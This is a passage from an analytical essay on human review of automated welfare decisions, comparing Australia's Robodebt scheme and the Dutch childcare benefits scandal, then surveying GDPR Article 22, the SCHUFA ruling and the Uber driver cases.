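Carney calculates that only about one Robodebt in 2,000 reached external review. The Royal Commission's count of tribunal rulings, given below, suggests a rate nearer one in 1,500. In the earlier imaginary example of 10,000 decisions, 40% of the people with wrong decisions appealed. At the Robodebt rates, even a tribunal that never made a mistake would have corrected fewer than one false debt in 1,000.

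Nobody knows how many debts internal reviewers cancelled. The department had not labelled Robodebt cases, so its staff had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings to find the ones that reached the tribunal. Carney reports that this took too much work to repeat for internal reviews. Everyone who went on to the tribunal had first been through an authorised review officer who left at least part of the debt standing. Their cases are therefore known failures of internal review, but calculating a miss rate would also require the number of successes.

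### What the department told its reviewers

Testimony to the Royal Commission suggests why an officer might have upheld a false debt. Luke Baker, an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, said that the way the debts arose "seemed bizarre or magical", according to InDaily's *Centrelink robodebt decisions ‘bizarre, magical’* (2023). He told the commission that the debt team had previously put an explanation of each debt on file, but that this was missing for Robodebts. Staff received no training in how to review a decision based on averaging.

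The algorithm was a simple division, and an officer who had seen it set out might have spotted the flaw within minutes. But the file did not show the calculation, so in this respect Baker faced evidential dependence.

But automation bias does not explain his position well, because he did not trust the output. He said that staff felt frustration and grief because the computer-generated debts were so far from their common sense. When they raised concerns, managers answered that the system was legal and "working as intended". An officer who upholds a debt after hearing this several times is following instructions, whether or not they trust the computer.

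A customer service worker who gave evidence under the name "Ms Smith" had been with the agency for more than 20 years when she told managers that it might be raising incorrect debts. She said that when she persisted, they gave her a formal caution and stopped her from serving customers with debt problems. She was not a reviewer, but a reviewer who heard about this would have had a good reason to keep quiet.

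These two people's accounts do not establish how most officers behaved, and some officers may have believed the debts were valid. Evidence from more senior levels makes it more likely that instructions were the main cause, because reviewers would have faced the same rules whether or not they believed in the debts.

Elizabeth Bundy ran the department's internal reviews in 2017. According to the Goulburn Post, she admitted at the Royal Commission that "flawed assumptions" underpinned the scheme.

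The next day, counsel assisting the commission asked Bundy about a 2017 tribunal ruling that Robodebts were not legally enforceable. She had not read it. She explained that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that a branch of 400 people could not read them all, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*. The branch only needed some way of noticing the few decisions that found the method itself unlawful, since those affected every similar file its reviewers handled.

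Bundy had not read the 2014 legal advice either, in which the government's own lawyers warned before the scheme began that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. She said it had been an extremely busy time and that she had assumed "these things had been resolved". She was deferring to colleagues who had supposedly checked the scheme, rather than to a machine. The officers below her were then likely to treat her assumption as a rule.

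The department said that under that rule it used averaging only as a last resort, which Bundy said meant after two failed attempts to contact the recipient. Counsel pointed out that there were other ways to get the information. The department could require it from employers, and its officers had done so under the older system. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that officials had previously used averaging "relatively seldom", and usually with the recipient's agreement. An officer applying the new meaning of "last resort" could read a file carefully, find that the person had missed two contacts, and uphold the debt in full compliance with policy.

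Missing evidence also mattered, because an appellant with payslips would have escaped the debt. But the law did not require appellants to produce payslips. A reviewer allowed to apply the Act could have cancelled the kitchen hand's debt because the papers already in the file did not prove it.

### Carney's ruling and the 430 others

Before deciding a robodebt case at the tribunal in March 2017, Carney used a statutory power to make the department answer questions of law, and invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions but did not attend. The submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. On 8 March he set the debt aside, holding that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that he ruled the same way four more times that year.

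His reasoning also bears on evidential dependence in general. A reviewer who asks whether the appellant has disproved the system's figure depends heavily on what is in the file, but if the reviewer asks whether the agency has proved the figure, a thin file counts against the agency. The burden of proof can therefore protect an appellant who has no documents, although only where the law puts it on the agency and the reviewer applies it.

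Most of Carney's colleagues also rejected averaging. Kyrou, a judge who has led the tribunal, cites the Royal Commission's totals for first-tier rulings between 2016 and 2022.

| First-tier rulings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not satisfied with a debt because it relied on averaging | 431 | 79% |
| Accepted averaging in the circumstances | about 114 | 21% |
| Total | about 545 | 100% |

In a parliamentary answer published as the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten gave a lower total of 424 cases in which the tribunal had found the use of averaging to be wrong. He seems to have been describing the same group, and his figure would still give 79% after rounding. The better figure is 431, because both the Canberra Times and Kyrou give it, and Kyrou cites pages of the commission's report.

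Carney's own figure of around 210, or 220 in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), counts only rulings that Robodebt was unlawful. The 431 also include rulings that an average did not show what the particular applicant had earned, and rulings on debts that relied only partly on averaging. Roughly half of the members' adverse rulings therefore found Robodebt unlawful, as Carney's did, while the rest protected the applicant without directly challenging the scheme.

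If all 545 debts were wrong, the tribunal missed this error in 21% of cases. The count runs until 2022, but members had an easier task after November 2019, when the Federal Court declared a Robodebt unlawful and the government stopped raising debts solely from averages. The miss rate in 2016 and 2017 may therefore have been higher. Some of the 114 rulings may have been right, though, which would lower the overall rate.

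Even so, the tribunal did far better than one would expect of people who defer to a computer. In a study by Beck and colleagues, online workers checking greenhouse gas figures caught only 31% of the errors that had to be found by applying a definition. Robodebt's flaw was of that kind, since the income total from tax records was correct and the mistake was to treat it as fortnightly income. Tribunal members had expertise, more time, no manager telling them that the system was legal, and an applicant who could describe an irregular working life in person.

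### Why about 114 rulings accepted averaging

Averaging would have given the right answer for someone paid the same amount every fortnight. If the tribunal's applicants resembled the department's clients in general, fewer than 55 of the 545 would have had steady pay. Steady pay would then explain at most half of the 114 acceptances, and probably fewer, because people with steady pay had less reason to appeal. In some of the other cases, the applicant may have agreed to an estimate because nobody could find the payslips.

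The Royal Commission's report, as quoted in The Canberra Times, identified a different weakness: these decisions did not consider "the relevant statutory provisions and legal principles" that might affect whether averaging was lawful. The members had approached the debt as a question of fact. If they found that the applicant had worked for the employer, and that the department had looked for better records but none existed, an average might seem the fairest estimate available.

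This does not look much like automation bias, because a member who reasoned this way would have accepted the same calculation from a clerk who did it by hand. Tribunal members also normally apply government policy unless the individual case gives them a strong reason not to. A member who believed that policy lawfully allowed averaging as a last resort would have looked for something unusual about the applicant, found nothing and upheld the debt. That is closer to instructed deference, even though no manager had given an instruction. The error was to assume that the policy was lawful, because the tribunal's usual deference to policy does not extend to a policy that contradicts the Act.

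One could argue that tribunal members showed automation bias in the weak form that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, because any of them could have consulted the Social Security Act. Carney called the legal question "a simple issue", but it was simpler for him than for most because he had almost 40 years of experience on the tribunal and had taught the subject. A colleague who held a short private hearing, with no lawyer for the applicant and no opposing party present, might never have heard the legal argument. They also could not look up Carney's ruling, because the tribunal had not published it.

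A narrower legal inquiry is therefore the better explanation of most of the 114, but it cannot fully explain every one. Anchoring could produce the same written decision. A member who began with the department's figure and looked for errors in it may have ended close to that figure because they started there, and then mentioned only the missing payslips in the written reasons.

### Rulings that the department ignored

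The department obeyed each ruling against it in that case but kept using averaging for everyone else. Carney calls this "administrative non-acquiescence", an American term. The reviewers had reached the right answer hundreds of times, so this was not a failure of review in the usual sense.

The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports Carney's evidence that the department had usually "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake. Yet the department did not appeal any adverse Robodebt ruling to the second tier. Its lawyers concluded that the decisions contained no error of law and gave no ground for a challenge. That is a strange reason not to appeal, because the department could go to the second tier as of right, and that tier reconsidered the facts as well as the law. The lawyers' conclusion is also hard to reconcile with continuing to use the method, because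 finding no legal error in a ruling that the method is unlawful comes close to agreeing with the ruling.

A recommendation from May 2018 gave another reason not to bring a challenge, which was that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the whole scheme. First-tier hearings were private and the rulings unpublished, whereas a second-tier case would have given everyone with a Robodebt something to cite. This is one document about one case, but it fits the absence of appeals from 431 rulings better than the lawyers' stated reason does.

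The department knew early on that it was losing at the tribunal. The exhibits of the Robodebt Royal Commission include an email with a subject line about a third debt set aside at the first tier, followed by "(now there's a fourth!)". In later cases, the department did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling, although its duty to litigate fairly required it to. No one told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the ruling either, although the secretary had a legal obligation to take account of relevant tribunal decisions. Shorten told parliament that in more than 500 cases, government lawyers never argued that any law allowed averaging. When officials did produce a legal argument, Holmes told a witness at the inquiry that it was "really unconvincing", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

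The department justified continuing to use averaging on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected it. Members who had not seen the contrary decisions accepted the method, and the department then used their acceptance as the reason to disregard those decisions. Their 114 rulings therefore did harm well beyond the 114 applicants. The department's position has some merit in principle, because a first-tier ruling settles only one case and an agency can't rewrite its policy whenever it loses. But the ordinary way to resolve a conflict between rulings is to appeal one of them to a higher level, and the department avoided doing that.

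The Royal Commission considered that the hardship could have been prevented at this point. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the government should have heeded the tribunal's decisions or, if it disagreed, appealed. Parliament has since required the tribunal's successor to publish rulings with significant legal or policy implications.

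Publicity eventually had an effect. In September 2017 Carney learned that the government would not renew his position at the tribunal. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that anyone had removed him to protect the scheme. In 2018 Carney published a law journal article arguing that the debts had no legal basis. The Royal Commission found that this article and another tribunal ruling led the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. In its draft advice in August 2018, the firm concluded that averaging was not permissible.

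Nobody asked for a final version, and the scheme continued for another 15 months. Ministers stopped raising debts solely from averages only after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, also advised against the scheme in September 2019. By then, two and a half years had passed since Carney's first ruling.

### What officials withheld from the Ombudsman

Tribunal members saw one debt at a time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, could examine the whole scheme and opened an investigation early in 2017, after heavy public criticism. The Ombudsman is not an appeal reviewer, because the office cannot substitute a new decision, but a finding that averaging was probably unlawful would have been hard to suppress. In the April 2017 report, however, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislative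 and policy requirements. Carney later called the failure to press the legal question "an unforgivable mistake".

He wrote that in 2018, before it was known what officials had withheld from the investigators. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a former senior official at the Department of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had earlier set out how it thought this happened. At a meeting on 16 January 2017, Wilson did not mention the 2014 legal advice against averaging. The Ombudsman later received that advice with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal and that officials had since revised the plan. The department withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was false.

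The Ombudsman also received newer legal advice from 2017 that supported the scheme. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer who wrote it had influenced it.

The anti-corruption commission's second finding was that Mark Withnell of Human Services misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including an official the Royal Commission had also found to have misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission made both findings on the balance of probabilities, and they are not convictions. It referred neither case to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

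Officials had deliberately created some of the Ombudsman's dependence on them for evidence. Even an unbiased investigator would have struggled to interpret the 2014 advice correctly, because the explanation that came with it was false and the instructions were missing.

But the deception is only part of the explanation. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, told the Royal Commission that he had doubted the scheme's lawfulness after his team's investigation. He could have referred the question to the tribunal but decided not to because his staff "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". He said he would have decided differently if he had known then what he knew by 2023. Carney also cites the Royal Commission's finding that the office had a culture of "keeping in with government", left strong powers unused and kept its doubts about legality out of its reports. Carney had first ruled on the legal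 question on 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report came out.

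## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: objections, courts and the risk model

Dutch parents who received childcare benefit had to prove that they had paid for childcare, whereas Australian law required the department to prove a debt. Until October 2019, the Netherlands' highest general administrative court let the tax authority reclaim a whole year's benefit from parents who could prove payment of only part of the cost.

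Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Many people remember the scandal as caused by a discriminatory algorithm.

But a parent could lose her benefit without any algorithm being involved. From 2013, a risk model picked applications for manual checks. Separately, fraud teams investigated whole groups of parents, for example because they used the same childminding agency. The "all or nothing" rule, which was older than the model, turned small shortfalls into large debts regardless of how a parent had come to officials' attention.

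### A €200 shortfall and an €8,000 debt

Childcare benefit covers between a third and 96% of a family's childcare costs, depending on income, and parents pay the rest. The benefits office, a division of the tax authority, pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €9,000 a year. She receives €8,000 in benefit and must pay the other €1,000 herself, but pays only €800. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who could not show that she had paid all of the year's costs had no right to any benefit for that year. The mother would have to repay the full €8,000 because she left €200 unpaid.

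Her figures are invented, but there were real cases like hers. The judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State), which had upheld the rule, later examined its own record in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). The report mentions a parent who could not account for €190 and had to repay thousands of euros. It also gives figures from other cases, which show how the rule compares with one that reclaims only the missing part.

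| | Benefit received | Not accounted for | Repayment under the strict rule | Repayment of the missing part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother in the example | €8,000 | €200 | €8,000 | €200 |
| One family, 2014 | €15,937 | €2,174 | €15,937 | €2,174 |
| The same family, 2015 | €15,937 | €8,016 | €15,937 | €8,016 |
| Parents in a 2011 ruling | €60,000 | €58,400 | €60,000 | €58,400 |

Parents who could account for almost nothing would have repaid nearly everything under either approach, so the strict rule mainly harmed parents who had made small mistakes.

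Parents with large debts could also lose the chance to repay gradually. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), if an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the office automatically added a label of deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking whether it was true. She could then no longer pay in instalments. Under the strict rule, a €200 shortfall could lead to a debt well over €3,000.

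### What the risk model scored and what officials saw

The benefits office adopted its risk classification model in 2013. The Council of State had already accepted the all-or-nothing rule in 2011 and 2012, so the model cannot have caused the rule or the first debts that came from it.

Amnesty's description of the model relies heavily on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The model's developers compared past applications that had turned out to be correct with ones that had not. They used several dozen weighted risk factors. A new application received points for each factor it met, and the total was its risk score. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. The model was partly self-learning, so its scoring could change without a programmer changing it.

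One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Suppose a "no" added two points and officials checked every application with ten or more. A Dutch parent with nine points would get her money automatically. A non-Dutch parent in the same circumstances would have eleven points, and the office would suspend her payments, because it did so as soon as an application was selected for checking.

The Dutch government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this argument, and the example shows why. The two extra points depend entirely on nationality, even if the model treats a Ghanaian and a German alike. How many selections this factor changed depends on its weight among several dozen others.

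The data protection authority found that the office had broken privacy law in three cases, and a committee of the lower house of parliament questioned the government about the finding (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The authority later imposed a fine of €2.75 million, according to the trade publication Computable. The office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities by January 2014, but it kept and used them.

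An official who checked a selected application did not know why it had scored highly. Suppose the mother's score was high mainly because she was not Dutch and had recently changed her working hours. Neither fact is evidence that she failed to pay the nursery, and an official who saw them could have discounted them. Without them, the official had only a strong hint that something in the file was wrong, which could anchor their judgment. Under the strict rule, even a missing signature on the childcare contract was enough to reclaim the full benefit.

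This finding shows what officials lacked but not how they behaved, so it is weak evidence of automation bias. They could still check a parent's entitlement by reading her contract and bank statements. They also had a financial reason to find fault in any file, whether or not the model had selected it. Amnesty reports that the office had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods.

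Biased checking could also have made the model look more accurate than it was. If officials searched high-scoring files more thoroughly, they would find more errors in them. A model that learned from those results would then give similar applications even higher scores.

The judges who heard appeals did not see the scores. The Raad van State reports that the use of risk profiles and nationality never emerged in its cases, because parents did not complain about it. Most parents could hardly have done so, since the office did not tell them how it had selected them.

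Even a judge who decided every case correctly would not have stopped the discrimination. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 Dutch parents and 100 of 1,000 parents of other nationalities have a small shortfall. If the office checks a tenth of the Dutch parents and half of the others, it will find about 10 shortfalls among the Dutch parents and 50 among the others. If all 60 parents appeal, a judge who applies the strict rule perfectly will uphold all 60 decisions. The unfairness is that the office never checked the other 90 or so Dutch parents with a shortfall, so their files never reach a court.

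### CAF 11 and searches by nationality

Benefits office staff also used nationality when they searched databases themselves to investigate fraud. Amnesty reports that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The original suspects made up at most 2.5% of that group.

In 2013, the tax authority set up a team called CAF to find businesses that helped parents commit fraud. Its eleventh investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Officials visited 16 of the agency's childminders that November and found no evidence of fraud. In April 2014, the authority nevertheless classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, nearly all of whom had dual nationality. If the risk model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, as its yes/no question about Dutch nationality suggests,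 their second nationality would not have raised their scores.

In many of its investigations, the team assumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of the parents were fraudsters. A reviewer who accepted this assumption would have started out believing that the parent was probably guilty. Although the number came from colleagues, it could have influenced reviewers in much the same way as a high risk score.

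Some CAF 11 parents won at the highest court, the Council of State, after losing both their objections and their first court appeals. On 8 March 2017, the Council held that the benefits office had stopped payments without due care and in breach of the rules on suspension. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the office's harsh treatment of 232 families in the case. Only a limited number of those families had taken their appeals as far as the Council of State.

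### Objections to the benefits office

Parents who disagreed with a decision first had to file an objection (*bezwaar*), a form of internal review, often without knowing what they had done wrong. According to Amnesty International, the authorities consistently refused to say which documents were missing or which information they thought was false. Parents also could not get subsidised legal aid at this stage, according to the Raad van State.

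The judges concluded that the office had used objections too little, if at all, to correct its mistakes and reconsider each family's circumstances. It seldom held hearings, so parents had little chance to explain, for example, that a payment had gone through a sister's account or that the childminder had lost the contract.

A 2021 lecture published by the Dutch national archives, the Nationaal Archief, contains a more serious allegation, that the fraud team itself handled objections from parents labelled with intent or gross negligence and rejected them automatically. If that is right, these parents had no review at all. A standing practice of rejecting every objection from one group is instructed deference, whatever the individual officials believed.

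An employee who handled objections from 2014 to 2016 wrote to parliament in November 2019 that the office had treated parents unfairly and without a sound legal basis. The employee had raised this with a supervisor several times, but nothing changed. This is one person's account, but it closely resembles the evidence of Luke Baker, the Australian review officer who distrusted the Robodebts he had to review.

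### Missing papers and late demands for proof

A parent whose objection failed could appeal to a district court and then to the Council of State. Dutch administrative courts normally test whether a decision was lawful when the agency made it, so their review is narrower than the Australian tribunal's. But the courts can investigate the facts themselves.

The benefits office issued separate decisions about advances, entitlement, repayment and instalments, often for several years, and parents had to challenge each one. The courts declared many appeals inadmissible, and parents had trouble paying the court fee and submitting their grounds for appeal on time. Subsidised legal aid was available for court appeals but, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, many parents still appeared without a lawyer.

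In the district courts, parents withdrew 21.2% of appeals before the hearing and 5.1% at or after it (Schuurmans, 2021). Schuurmans, a law professor who sat on the external committee that oversaw the Council of State's self-examination, was shocked by the figures because administrative law is meant to be accessible. Some parents may have withdrawn because the office conceded, but others probably gave up.

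The law required the office to send the court every document relevant to a case. Parents and lawyers told the Council of State's reviewers that papers they had submitted were missing from the court files. In some cases, the court let them submit further information. According to the Nationaal Archief lecture, the office also withheld documents that showed parents were entitled to the benefit, and notes of phone calls in which parents had asked for information.

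It is unclear how much the highest court, the Council of State (Raad van State), knew about this. The lecture describes district courts complaining to the Council about withheld information. The Council acknowledges that outside investigators found the office had withheld documents, but reports that this did not emerge in the appeals it heard. Both accounts could be true if the complaints reached the Council outside those appeals, but then its judges had been warned that their files might be incomplete.

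Delays made it harder for parents to prove what they had paid. The office began systematic checks only after 2009, and in 2014 it was still issuing decisions about the years 2005 to 2009. A parent might therefore have to prove a payment from seven or eight years earlier. Before 2012, the office paid the benefit directly to parents, many of whom kept no record of passing it on to the childminder. In June 2016, the Council of State ruled that the office could not reclaim money if it had asked for documents, received them and then left them untouched for at least three years.

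Some of the parents who lost had no good case, so it would be wrong to count every unsuccessful appeal as a failure of review. *Recht vinden bij de rechtbank* (2021), the district courts' own report, which the Raad van State quotes at length, describes many of the early appeals as straightforward. Most judges recalled little reason to doubt the office's decisions between 2010 and 2014, because parents often had no proof of any payment. Some courts also saw strong signs that parents had knowingly abused the scheme. However, these are the recollections of judges with a reputation to protect, and missing records would have made honest parents look the same as dishonest ones.

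### A precedent that lasted until October 2019

Between 2008 and 2020, the Council of State received 1,875 appeals about childcare benefit and ruled on 1,591 of them. About 1,000 of the rulings concerned decisions that had reduced a parent's entitlement to zero.

The law required parents to pay part of the childcare costs, but did not specify what should happen if they paid too little. The benefits office took the law to mean that these parents lost the entire benefit, and in 2011 and 2012 the court agreed. The judges gave weight to parliament's decision not to include a hardship clause, and to the need to prevent fraud. They had made only 22 rulings on childcare benefit by the end of 2010, and the first cases about the all-or-nothing rule involved parents who could not prove any payments. From late 2012, the judges applied the rule to parents who had proved part of their costs.

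The office had a serious argument for the rule. If parents had to repay only the contribution they had skipped, they would risk nothing by skipping it, and the office had few means of catching them. That is a reason to add a penalty to the unpaid amount, but not to make the mother in the example repay 40 times what she left unpaid.

The district court in Rotterdam disagreed with the strict rule and was already reducing benefits in proportion to the shortfall. It explained its reasons in a letter to the Council of State, and judges from both levels discussed it at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Council of State's judges later discussed the letter among themselves and kept the rule. They never replied or addressed Rotterdam's arguments in their rulings. From 2014 through 2019, they issued 981 rulings on childcare benefit, though many concerned other questions.

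Other district judges had less reason to depart from the rule because, according to the Nationaal Archief lecture, they knew that a ruling in a parent's favour would be overturned on appeal. This also protected the precedent, because fewer judges challenged it and so fewer reasoned objections reached the highest court.

More than 60 judges took part in the Council of State's childcare cases over the years, and they debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. Some judges and staff lawyers later said that colleagues had strongly emphasized consistent rulings, and that they had found it hard to raise their unease about particular outcomes.

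From 2015, the judges also avoided some of the worst outcomes by arranging about 100 settlements between parents and the office. The settlements helped those families, but the judges now believe they also delayed a change in the rule. While the court still insisted on the rule, it kept no register of the settlements and did not tell the district courts about them, so district judges applying the rule had no way of knowing that the court often avoided it.

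At hearings, the office's representatives had also given the judges misleading assurances about what happened to parents afterwards. They said that parents could repay what they could afford over 24 months and that the office would not collect the rest, unless there had been intent or gross negligence. But the office ignored some of a family's other debts when it worked out what the family could afford. Disputes over collection went to the civil courts, so the administrative judges rarely saw the results.

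On 23 October 2019, the Council of State abandoned the rule in two rulings that required the office to consider proportionality. The judges had reinterpreted the relevant provisions, which Parliament had not changed, and they now accept that they could and should have done so earlier. Most legal scholars who have since written about the old interpretation think it was wrong, although a minority defend it. The judges point out that they had heard no such criticism from scholars before the rulings.

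In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the highest administrative court should have set the law aside by applying general principles of good administration. Van Ettekoven (2021), the president of the court's judicial division, replied that it was very unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the court's legal reasoning. The court nevertheless apologised to parents later in 2021.

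### What would have changed the outcome

The mother with the €200 shortfall would have lost even if the judge had read all her evidence before looking at the office's decision. Another document would not have helped, because she had not paid the money. She needed a judge who was free to reject the rule. In a district court, her case is therefore an example of instructed deference, in which the instruction came from precedent. The Council of State had no higher court to obey and was following its own earlier rulings, which it could change.

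If she had paid the full €1,000 but the court had never received the receipt for the last €200, the failure would have been evidential dependence. With that receipt, she would have won even under the strict rule.

Automation bias is much harder to find. It may well have affected the first manual check, when officials knew that the model had selected the application, but those officials were making the original decision, not hearing an appeal. The judges did not know about the model's risk scores, so they cannot have deferred to them.

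General trust in the tax authority does not explain the judges' behaviour well either. From 2016, while still upholding the all-or-nothing rule, the Council of State limited reclaims to five years, stopped the office from reclaiming money over rounding differences and ruled in favour of the CAF 11 parents. Judges who trusted the office too much would probably have sided with it on those questions too.

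Anchoring is more plausible. Judges who had seen many parents with no proof of payment may have been slow to notice that later cases were different. This would be difficult to establish even now, because judges' deliberations are secret. A second parliamentary inquiry, which published its report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in 2024, questioned a judge named Cooijmans, who had heard these cases in Rotterdam. The chair promised that the committee would respect the secrecy of deliberations (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

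### The Palmen memo and unfinished redress

In March 2017, two days after the CAF 11 ruling, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, drafted a memo that called the office's conduct reprehensible and recommended compensating the parents. A later investigation by the accounting firm PwC, cited by the Raad van State, found that the office ultimately did nothing with the memo. The public learned of the memo only in October 2020.

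In 2013, officials also concluded that it was disproportionate to reclaim a whole year's benefit over the smallest shortfall, as the all-or-nothing rule required, but their plan to change the practice failed. The office continued the practice, just as the Australian department continued its own after the Robodebt rulings.

The lower house of parliament endorsed the recommendations of *Blind voor mens en recht* in 2024. In January 2025, a member was still asking the government for a better response, in a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to the use of data profiling to select people for fraud checks because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

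The government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for redress in December 2024, when the government hoped to finish the work by 2027. In January 2025, an emergency committee concluded that the work would take another 15 to 20 years, until at least 2040, unless the approach changed. It recommended that a private foundation handle most of the work. Palmen was still in the post in 2026 under a new prime minister.

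## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Australian benefit recipients and Dutch parents could ask a person to review their cases, but this helped few of them. Newer laws on algorithmic decisions also rely heavily on human review. Some require only that a person take part. Others require the person to have the authority to change the result, the competence to judge it and the relevant information. They are much less specific about how long the person must spend on a case or who must prove that the review was real.

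### A human before the decision or after it

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and is based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or legislation authorises it.

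An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where legislation authorises the automation, it must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The regulation's non-binding preamble lists human review among these measures, but Article 22 does not. A benefits agency would normally rely on legislation, so the vaguer requirement of "suitable measures" applies to it.

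The right to human review under Article 22 also depends on the first decision having been solely automated. Suppose an official reads "probably an undeclared couple" on a screen and stops a woman's benefit. If reading the label counts as human involvement, the decision was not solely automated, and Article 22 gives her no right to a human review. Social security law may still let her appeal, but a suspended driver or a rejected borrower may have no other right to a review. Organisations therefore have a reason to have a hurried employee sign off on the first decision.

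European data protection regulators have tried to close this gap with guidelines under which token human involvement does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's AI Act and Britain's new data protection rules divide the two stages differently.

| Law | Human in the first decision | Human after a challenge |
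|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Required for significant decisions, with three exceptions | Required if the organisation relied on a contract or consent |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | Oversight required for high-risk systems | Not required, but the person can ask for an explanation |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Mostly not required, except where the decision uses sensitive data | Required if no human was meaningfully involved in a significant decision |

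### A lender who nearly always follows the score

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered what "solely" means when a human is present but rarely departs from a score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave it a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score led to refusal almost every time.

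The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If they had ruled that the lender alone made a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the score worked.

Under this judgment, it does not matter whether the lender's staff follow the score because they trust it too much, have nothing else to go on, or have orders to refuse everyone below a threshold. A claimant therefore does not have to prove an employee's state of mind. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", and a lender could agree with most scores even after checking them properly.

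The remedy is also awkward. If SCHUFA made the automated decision, it has to provide the human reviewer, who can correct a debt recorded against the wrong customer but cannot grant the loan.

### Uber's two reviewers in Kraków

Dutch courts have examined a supposed human review in more detail. Uber permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two team members had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm De Clercq.

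In a parallel case that year, the court did find that Ola, another ride-hailing company, had subjected drivers to automated decisions. The drivers' lawyer told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, as far as he knew, no court had made such a finding about workers before.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the Uber ruling for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers. The court also noted that Uber had not made clear how qualified or knowledgeable the employees were, according to a translation in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). Worker Info Exchange supported the drivers' case, but the barristers' chambers Fountain Court quotes the same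 central finding, that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The district court accepted a description of the two-person procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the same procedure had worked as described in these cases. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. Such figures would be easy to produce if the conversations were routine.

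The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made human intervention plausible enough for the court. That is a weak test, because an employee who trusts the fraud software can hold an interview and ignore the answers. But a reviewer who holds an interview relies less on the software's evidence, since the driver can tell the reviewer something the software did not record.

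In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different set of decisions, made between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

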